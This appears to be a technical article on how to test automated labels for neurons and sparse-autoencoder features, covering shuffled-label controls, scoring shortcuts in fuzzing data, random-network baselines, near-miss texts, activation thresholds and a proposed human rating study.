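Random labels usually score very badly. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates labels for neurons in image models, found that the correct labels for 50 output neurons consistently scored high and randomly chosen labels scored low. When Huang and colleagues paired OpenAI's 300 high-scoring labels with random neurons, the average F1 score fell from 0.56 to 0.00.

They also tested whether a label describes a group of neurons. For each label, they trained a probe, which is a weighted sum of the group's activations, to detect text that fits the label. The group contained either random neurons or the neurons whose own labels were closest in meaning to the label under test.

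| Neurons in the group | F1 with matching neurons | F1 with random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, without a probe | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Sixteen random neurons score almost as high as the 16 labeled ones, probably because a trained probe can find traces of most subjects in any 16 neurons. Without this control, a reader would conclude that labels describe 16 neurons better than one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference shrinks in larger groups because the smaller groups already contain most of the relevant neurons.

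### Which label to swap in

In a collection of thousands of labels, a random one will nearly always concern an unrelated subject, so it is easy to outscore. The invented feature for quotations from court judgments shows how much the choice of control label matters. The scores below are for ten activating texts and ten random negatives. The negatives include one match report and four formal texts.

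| The feature's own label | Swapped label | Own score | Swapped score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Quotation from a court judgment" | "Football match report" | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| "Quotation from a court judgment" | "Citation of a court case" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "Formal writing" | "Football match report" | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| "Formal writing" | "Official or technical prose" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

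"Formal writing" scores 0.35 higher than the football label, although it would also fit any lease or statute. Swapping in an unrelated label can therefore show that a label is better than a wrong one, but not that it is narrow enough.

The good label beats the label of a similar feature by only 0.05, because most quotations from judgments come with a citation and random texts seldom contain either. The contribution is zero for "formal writing" and "official or technical prose" because the two labels fit the same texts. A small contribution can mean that the label is too broad, or that the label is good and the features are alike.

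Near misses distinguish these cases. If the ten negatives cite a case without quoting from it, "quotation from a court judgment" would still fit none of them, while "citation of a court case" and both broad labels would fit all ten. McCann's proposed discrimination score relies on such negatives.

When researchers shuffle a collection's labels, the average swapped score also depends on how many of the labels are broad. If half the labels were like "official or technical prose" and half like "football match report", random swaps would average about 0.63 on this feature. A high average after shuffling suggests a problem with the collection, but a low average doesn't mean that every label in it is specific. A label that fits every text scores 0.50 on every feature, including its own.

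### A rule that never reads the label

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, preprint, October 30, 2026) leaves out the label and examines how well a simple rule can score using only information about how researchers built the test items.

The main data are fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. In each run, a language model judges the marked tokens in 25 short texts, 20 of which activate the feature. Neuronpedia cuts each of these 20 to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token, at the centre, in 91.3% of cases. The software marks the tokens with strong activations, which almost always include the central one.

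The software uses a random-number generator to place the marks in the five non-activating texts. It restarts the generator from the same seed for each text, so the marks always fall in the same places, which almost never include the centre.

A rule that accepts a text whenever the centre token has a mark gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels and texts. A rule that uses only the number of marks, which averages 1.9 on activating texts and 3.6 on the others, gets 0.969.

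A rule like this scores 0.5 only if its cue is equally common in activating and non-activating texts. Chen found cues in other data too, though not always the same ones.

| Fuzzing items | Cue | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language models' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small (500 features) | Mark on the centre token | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small (500 features) | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
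| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B (12 features) | Mark on the centre token | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B (12 features) | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Built with Delphi's current code (50 features) | No mark on the 25th token | 0.978 | Not available |

The Gemma texts are longer and not centred, which removes position as a cue but leaves the number of marks as one. Delphi no longer centres its texts by default, but it always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in a non-activating text, while only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there. A rule that calls a text non-activating whenever its 25th token is marked therefore scores (0.957 + 1) / 2, or about 0.978.

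Chen also noticed that Delphi uses the same seed to choose texts for the explainer and for the test. As a result, the explainer had already read 10 of the 50 test texts for every feature.

OpenAI's 2023 data for simulation scoring contain a different cue, the order of the texts, because the files list each neuron's five most activating texts first. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it could not have used this cue.

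The figure of 0.979 depends on reconstructed marks, because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had them. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had run. An error in that inference would change only the positions of the marks in the non-activating texts. If those positions were random, about 21% of these texts (3.6 marks in 17 places) would have a mark on the centre by chance. The rule would then score 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of 1,001 runs. The rule that counts marks is unaffected, since the counts follow from the stored activations.

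### Did the scorers use the cue?

A model that relied entirely on the centre mark would have scored about 0.98, so a score of 0.838 suggests that the models were doing something else. Items on which the mark gives the wrong answer provide more direct evidence. Chen looked for these in the runs of three language models on another 50 features and found only 16 per model.

Eleven of the 16 texts were activating texts without a mark on the centre. The models correctly accepted nine, nine and ten of these (82% to 91%), compared with only 69% to 79% of activating texts with a mark there. They also correctly rejected all five non-activating texts with a mark on the centre. The models therefore don't seem to have relied on the mark, but nine out of eleven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 95%.

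It is less clear whether the models used the number of marks. They tended to do better on features where the counting rule also did well, with a rank correlation of about 0.3, but the models and the rule may both do better on features active on only a few tokens.

Swapping labels would test whether a model's score depends on them. A model that still scored 0.8 with the wrong labels would have to be using something else. Chen reports such a swap for detection, the task that shows the texts without marks. On the same 50 features, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.803 with the right labels and 0.504 with shuffled ones. There is no such comparison for fuzzing.

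### Texts without the cue

Simulation scores have the same problem with centred texts. On the 500 GPT-2 features, predicting activity only on the centre token gives an average correlation of 0.732. Chen first tried to fix this by joining four stored snippets into one longer passage, but position was still a cue because the peaks now lay at the centres of the four pieces. A rule based on those positions scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476.

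For the second repair, Chen cut 64-token windows of natural text from a corpus of web pages. Each of the 49 features usually had five windows around places where it is active and five chosen at random. Chen placed the peak at a random position in each activating window. Predicting activity at the centre now gave a correlation of 0.003, and the best single position, chosen afterwards, gave only 0.015.

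Chen scored the labels on these windows with two models, Jev and Llama 3.1 8B. Jev returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, and its maker doesn't disclose its design or training data. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B.

| Scorer | Correlation with the right label | Correlation with a shuffled label | Features on which the right label did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 | 46 of 49 |
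| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 | 41 of 49 |

Nearly all of each score depends on having the right label. The scores are much lower than on the stored snippets, where Jev averaged 0.478 on the same features. But the new windows are also longer, and half of them are random, so the cue may not explain the whole drop.

Some of Jev's score could still come from recognizing a window's subject without knowing which token matters. Chen separated these effects, attributing 0.285 to differences between tokens within a window and 0.045 to differences between windows. This separation is useful for judging broad labels. If a feature responds only to opening quotation marks, the label "court judgments" might help a scorer pick the right windows, but it would not help it find the right tokens.

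A shuffled score near zero doesn't show that the labels are narrow. If a label fits all tokens equally well, the scorer predicts the same activation everywhere, which gives no useful correlation for any feature.

Shuffling labels can also underestimate how well a scorer could do without them. Chen trained a small model on the stored snippets to predict activity from the label and the text. It scored 0.526 on new features, and shuffling the labels reduced its score to 31% of that. But the same model trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83% of the original score. A wrong label can mislead a scorer, while a model trained without labels learns to use whatever other information the items contain. Chen therefore recommends checking that a score exceeds that of the best label-free rule on the same items, and that shuffling the labels lowers it to that level or below.

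Giving each non-activating text the marks of a randomly chosen activating one would repair fuzzing. Both groups would then have the same distribution of marks, so any rule based on marks alone would score 0.5 on average. Chen proves this but does not build such items. Jedryszek and Crook used nearly the same repair in their protein experiment, and it reduced their position rule's score to chance.

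The cue may matter less for comparing features than for judging their absolute scores. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the stored snippets and the natural windows, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen's prespecified test did not show that the cue changed the ranking. But in trials on artificial rankings, the test was reliable only when the cue made up at least 70% of the stored score, so it could easily miss a smaller effect.

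### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Instead of changing the label, researchers can replace the network with one that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
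- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- a similar random model that keeps the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input
- the model as it was before training began
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives a token a new random embedding every time it occurs

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. The scores are AUROC values, so guessing gives 0.5.

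In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored relatively low. This partly agrees with Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which found that label scores distinguished trained from random one-layer networks. The title of Heap and colleagues' paper makes a stronger claim than its text, which reports similar scores "in many settings".

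The paper also shows individual features from the largest model. The randomized examples in this table come from the version that keeps the trained embeddings.

| Network | Label, shortened | What the printed texts share | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | The color "black" | "Black" | 0.993 |
| Randomized | The token "record" | "record" | 0.969 |
| Randomized | Body parts or objects held in the hand | "hand", mostly in "on the other hand" | 0.917 |
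| Randomized | Everyday words for a person's state, feelings, actions or possessions | "weary" | 0.803 |
| Randomized | Various nouns, including objects and concepts | "blind" | 0.665 |
| Noise control | Articles, conjunctions, prepositions, nouns and adjectives | Nothing obvious | 0.497 |

The label "record" is specific and accurate. A random network still processes the same token in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to a single word, and a label naming that word scores well because it describes the feature correctly. Trained and random networks can therefore get similar scores without the labels being vague. The similarity is evidence that a good label score doesn't show that the network has learned the concept.

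Broad labels do pass in other rows. The label for "weary" covers a large part of everyday vocabulary but scores 0.803. Its mention of feelings is enough because, as with the label "stop", the scorer only has to recognize the right word. The label for "hand" is wrong about the meaning in most of the printed texts, but it still leads the scorer to the right word.

The noise control resembles Bolukbasi and colleagues' random sets of sentences, since its features have no consistent words to respond to. The explainer still wrote a label for all 16 printed control features, and nearly all the labels are lists of word classes. These labels score 0.49 on average, so fuzzing rejects labels of this kind when the feature has no pattern.

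Heap and colleagues based their scoring on Delphi, and their version may have placed marks as Chen describes. If so, the marks' positions were a cue in the noise control too, and a scorer that used them would have done better than chance. Their scorer did no better than chance, which suggests that it was ignoring the positions.

To find a difference that the label scores miss, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. They used entropy, which is zero if all the activation falls on one token and grows as it spreads over more:

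entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In randomized ones it was generally lower, because features responded to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high label scores. One such feature responds to the first parts of surnames, such as "Dun" in Dunham, and its label scores 0.900.

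Entropy is only a rough measure of how abstract a feature is, since the noise control also has high entropy. The study covers one family of models and one explainer. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained model than from a random one.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model intact and randomized part of the SAE instead. They built three baselines, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. The first fixes the decoder's directions at random values. The second lets those directions move, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. The third fixes the encoder's weights at random values, so training can change only how strong a signal must be to activate a feature and what the feature adds to the rebuilt state.

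The baselines reached 0.87 on label scoring, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They were also close on tests of how well single features match known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). The label scores come from a single training run, so the 0.03 gap could be noise.

These baselines are only partly random. With a fixed decoder, the encoder can still learn which texts should activate each feature. The fixed encoder is the most relevant case for labels, because it largely determines in advance which texts activate each feature. But like the random directions in BERT, its directions are applied to the states of a trained model, which places similar texts close together. If a random direction happens to pick out texts about football, "football" is a correct label for it.

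Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. Each state combined a few directions from a set of 3,200, some of which occurred much more often than others. Three of the four kinds of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in these states but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. An SAE can therefore rebuild a model's states fairly well from features that mostly differ from the ones that produced them. An explainer could still accurately describe which texts activate each of the SAE's features.

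## What the tests share, where they differ and how they mislead

Each of these tests changes one thing, such as the texts, the label or the network, and checks whether the result changes. What the test changes determines which of the three faults it can detect.

| Test | Held fixed | What changes | Vague | Overbroad | Shared | Who has done it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets mixed into the labelling | Labellers, corpus | Texts from a feature or a random draw | In part | No | No | People |
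| Intruder task | Four activating texts, no label | One non-activating text | No | No | No | People and models |
| Random negatives | Label | Activating or random text | Yes | Only if the label fits many random texts | No | Mostly models |
| Near misses | Label | Activating or resembling text | Yes | Yes, for that kind of near miss | Sometimes | People (He and colleagues) and models |
| Texts written from the label | Label | New texts that fit it | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly models |
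| Texts that activate only a similar feature | Label | Which of the two features is active | Yes | Often | Yes | McCann's proposal, not yet run |
| Random swapped label | Texts, scorer | Label | Yes | No | No | Models |
| Similar feature's label | Texts, scorer | Label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently nobody |
| Randomized network | Labelling method | Trained or random network | No | No | No | Models |

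Random sets, intruder tasks and randomized networks don't test individual labels. Swapping in a similar feature's label can reveal any of the three faults but can't show which one it is, so another test has to identify it.

A contrastive test can also lead researchers to reject a good label or accept a bad one. Some errors come from the feature, and others from the choice of texts or the raters.

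### Features that deserve a broad label

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of such features from the states of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained, to test whether the features were accidents of training. The new SAE learned almost no such features, which suggests that they reflect something in the model itself.

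Some of these features respond to any noun, verb, adjective or adverb. For many of them in early layers, word class predicts activity with an AUC of about 0.8, which equals balanced accuracy for a yes-or-no prediction. Heap and colleagues' explainer wrote similar lists of word classes for features with no pattern, so a label's wording alone cannot show whether it is too broad.

Testing whole texts doesn't work for such a feature either. Nearly every 32-token text contains a noun or a verb, so there are almost no non-activating texts to use as negatives, and the test has to compare individual tokens instead.

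Other common features depend on position. Gao and colleagues found that the same two features were always the most frequently active in several SAEs for GPT-2 small. One is active on about 40% of tokens, increasingly towards the end of the context. The other is active on about 35% and is more active near the beginning. An explainer that is given short snippets is not told where in the context they came from, so it will probably describe their content. A better contrast would be the same sentence placed early and late in a document.

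For a few features, no fixed label may work. Sun and colleagues describe a pair of features that seemed to distinguish casino facts from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They amplified one feature of such a pair while the model wrote, and had a language model judge which feature's examples the result resembled. The judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases for the best pairs when the examples came from the same document, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. A label for such a feature would have to be very vague to cover every document, because a specific one would fail outside its own. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the common features they studied, so it is unclear how many have a correct broad label.

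Comparing how common the label and the feature are is a simple check:

share of texts the label fits / share of texts that activate the feature = recall / precision

A label with perfect recall has a precision of 0.1 if it fits ten times as many texts as activate the feature, and a precision of 1 if it fits the same number, however broad it sounds. The same formula works for tokens.

A broad label can also pass a careful test against near misses. Templeton and colleagues found a feature active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme. It was inactive on the same misspelling in directions written in English, so "typos" was too broad. But it was also active on division by zero and invalid inputs, so "typos in code" was too narrow. They settled on a label covering a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspect many other features also represent such errors.

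Benchmarks can leave out this kind of feature. *ContextBench* (2025), which tests methods for modifying texts to activate chosen features, discards features active more than 2% of the time because the results could be hard to interpret. That is reasonable for its purpose, but it doesn't measure how well these methods work on the most common features.

### Near misses that expose the feature

When a label fits a near miss, the label may be too broad, which is the usual conclusion, or the feature may have failed to respond to a text of the kind it normally detects.

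Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. Instead of using labels, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating texts for each feature and asked for ten new ones like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

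To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, people compared some of them with a feature's activating texts, without knowing whether the text they were judging activated the feature. They rated 79% of the 62 texts that did not activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did.

The 6% rate applies only to fairly common features that remain active when a text is cut short. Filtering for these features removed 79% of those Tian and colleagues had sampled, so the rate for all features could be quite different.

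Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead. An algebra problem would then count against the label "mathematics", although the label describes the rest of the feature's activity well. Checking which other features are active on the near miss would help identify such cases.

A similarity search makes this problem worse because it looks for these gaps. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 quotations from court judgments, and a feature is active on 900 of them and on no other texts. The label "quotation from a court judgment" has a precision of 0.9. The non-activating texts most similar to the activating ones are probably the other 100 quotations. If all the near misses come from those 100, the label fits every one and its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as for the label "formal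 writing".

Researchers disagree about whether to blame the label or the feature when a label also fits texts that don't activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a concept that is also present in non-activating inputs as a sign that the explanation is too generic. Tian and colleagues argue that this makes sense for neurons, which are part of the model, but that an SAE feature is a learned approximation and can itself be defective. For someone who wants to predict the feature's activity, Oikarinen and colleagues are right, since the label gives wrong predictions either way. But the distinction matters for deciding what to fix, because a more precise label helps only if the activating texts share something that the near misses lack.

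Readers who haven't seen the label can look for such a difference. If they can separate the near misses from the activating texts, the label is probably missing something. If they can't, the feature may have a gap, or it may depend on a detail that people overlook.

Tian and colleagues also found indirect evidence of overbroad labels. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they attributed this to the descriptions sometimes being too general and imprecise.

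### Where inactivity begins

Whether a text counts as a near miss also depends on the threshold above which a feature counts as active. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to other San Francisco landmarks. If any activation above zero counts, a text about Alcatraz may activate the feature, which would make the label "Golden Gate Bridge" too narrow. With a higher threshold, the same text becomes a near miss that this label correctly rejects, and the label "San Francisco landmarks" becomes overbroad.

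A single activation threshold can't work for every feature or model. van der Ben and colleagues counted a Pythia-160M feature as active only if its maximum activation was above 0.1, but for Apertus-8B they required a maximum above 100. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) divides each activation by the feature's own maximum, because one feature may never reach a level that another almost always exceeds. Oikarinen and colleagues found it hard to choose one threshold for all neurons, and measures that use the strength of activation did somewhat better in their tests.

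Some SAEs build a threshold into each feature. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines one such SAE for Gemma 3 27B and finds that only 11.6% of active features are within 10% of their threshold. This suggests that few of the activating texts are borderline, but it doesn't show how many inactive texts fall just below the threshold, and those are the ones likely to become near misses.

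In SAEs that keep only the k strongest features at each token, a feature can also become inactive because others outrank it. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked which features of GPT-2 stayed active. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those furthest above it dropped out 0.6% of the time. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, but changing the number of features in the SAE made little difference.

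Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite across several kinds of SAE. Sensitivity fell as SAEs gained features and rose when more features were active at once. The studies used different models and ways of writing new texts, so it is hard to say which pattern is more general. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also use "rare" for features active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, which is more often than most SAE features. They add that some features may track exact wording, and these should stop activating when a text is paraphrased.

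A labelling study can avoid most borderline cases by using texts that activate the feature above a tenth of its maximum, and near misses that fall well below the cutoff. It should also report the result for all texts, because leaving out the weak activations can make a narrow label look better.

### Near misses chosen by a single measure

Near misses test a label only on differences that the search for them ignores. The table shows this for three labels of the invented feature, which activates on quotations from court judgments. A search by subject returns leases and statutes without quotations. A search by punctuation returns quotations from ministers and football managers. The scores are balanced accuracies for a scorer that makes no mistakes.

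| Label | Near misses by subject | Near misses by punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| "Legal writing" | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "Quotation" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Quotation from a court judgment" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Either search alone gives one of the overbroad labels a perfect score. Averaging the scores from the two searches gives both labels 0.75, which hides that each fails completely on one kind of near miss. Reporting the lower score is better.

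### Whether near misses make raters stricter

People may apply a label more strictly after reading many texts that almost fit it. The following two memory experiments provide some evidence for this, though neither tested it with labels.

In Benjamin's *Recognition memory and introspective remember/know judgments*, 70 students studied a list of items and then tried to recognize them among new ones. For half the students, the new items came from the same categories as the studied ones, such as other animals if the list included animals. These students recognized 79% of the studied items, compared with 89% for students whose new items came from unrelated categories. The studied items were equally familiar to both groups, so Benjamin attributes the difference to the first group using a stricter standard for judging that they had studied an item.

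If label raters behaved the same way, a label's measured recall would drop by ten points even though the label and the activating texts stayed the same.

Cox and Dobbins (2011), in *The striking similarities between standard, distractor-free, and target-free recognition*, found much less adjustment. Across three experiments, people accepted items at similar rates whether a test mixed studied and new items or contained only one kind, even when they knew the test's makeup. But the experiments didn't vary how similar the new items were to the studied ones, so they don't rule out Benjamin's effect.

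A two-choice test largely avoids the problem, because the rater only picks the text that fits the label better and doesn't have to decide how well a text must fit to count as a match.

### How many correct answers are enough

A rater who guesses on 20 two-choice items will get 10 right on average. The chance of getting at least 15 right is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

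where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right. The chance of at least 14 is 0.058. A one-sided p-value below 0.05 therefore takes 15 correct answers.

With 50 useless labels, about one would reach 15 by luck, and the chance that at least one does is 65%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of labels tested, so with 50 labels a p-value has to be below 0.001.

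| Items per label | Labels tested | Correct answers needed | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 75% | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 15 | 62% | 99% |
| 20 | 50 | 18 | 9% | 68% |
| 40 | 50 | 31 | 44% | 99% |

With 20 pairs and 50 labels, even a label that leads to 90% accuracy fails the test about a third of the time, so a failure is weak evidence against it. Using 40 pairs largely solves this for good labels. Having three people judge the same 20 pairs is not a substitute, because an unusual text can mislead all three.

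Passing shows only that the label is better than guessing. A label that identifies the right answer in half the pairs and leaves the rest to guessing has a true accuracy of 75% and can pass.

### A combined design

The following study could test 40 labels with people as both labellers and raters:

1. Choose 40 features in 20 pairs, so that each feature has a partner with similar activity. Leave out features active on more than 10% of tokens, which need a token-level test. Add a few features with known triggers, to check that raters can do the task.
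2. Divide the corpus by document into one part for writing labels and another for testing them.
3. Mix 40 sets of ten activating texts with 20 sets of ten random texts. Labellers don't know which are which. They write a label only if it fits at least eight of the ten texts, and otherwise answer "no pattern". Nobody changes a label after this step.
4. Have other people judge each label on 40 pairs of texts from the second part of the corpus, each with one activating text and one random text. Repeat with 40 near misses, half from a search by subject and half from a search by form.
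5. Use another 40 pairs in which one text activates only this feature and the other activates only its partner. One rater sees a pair with the feature's own label, and a different rater sees it with the partner's.
6. Ask separately whether each label fits 20 new activating texts and 20 random ones. This catches labels that are too narrow, which two-choice questions can miss.

The table gives the expected results for the feature that responds to quotations from court judgments. Its partner responds to citations of court cases, and we assume the partner's label is as good or bad as the feature's own. The figures are averages for careful raters and are based on the same rates of fit as the invented example at the start.

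| | Vague: "text that conveys information" | Overbroad: "formal writing" | Accurate: "quotation from a court judgment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fit at least 8 of 10 texts in a random set | Always | 1 set in 80 | Almost never |
| Fits new activating texts | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Fits random texts | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Correct choices against random texts | 20 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
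| Correct choices against near misses | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Correct choices against the partner's texts | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| The same pairs with the partner's label | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

With 40 labels, the corrected threshold is 30 correct choices out of 40. "Formal writing" would reach it against random texts about 84% of the time, so the decision should rest on the near misses, where that label would almost never pass and the accurate one nearly always would.

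In the last row, when raters are given "citation of a court case", the accurate label's partner, they choose the other text in 36 of the 40 pairs. Swapping the first two labels makes no difference. A shared label such as "court cases" would do well against leases and ministers' statements, but its score would drop to about 20 out of 40 against the partner's texts.

If the labellers write labels for 7 of the 20 random sets, their label for a real feature is weak evidence of a pattern.

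Each label needs 200 judgments, so all 40 labels need 8,000. At 15 seconds per judgment, eight raters splitting the work would each need a little over four hours, not counting the control features.

If a label fails only on the near misses, people who haven't seen the label should try to separate those texts from activating ones. If they succeed, the label needs rewriting. Otherwise, the study should report a possible gap in the feature and keep the failed score next to the label, so that nobody relies on the label to predict when the feature is active.
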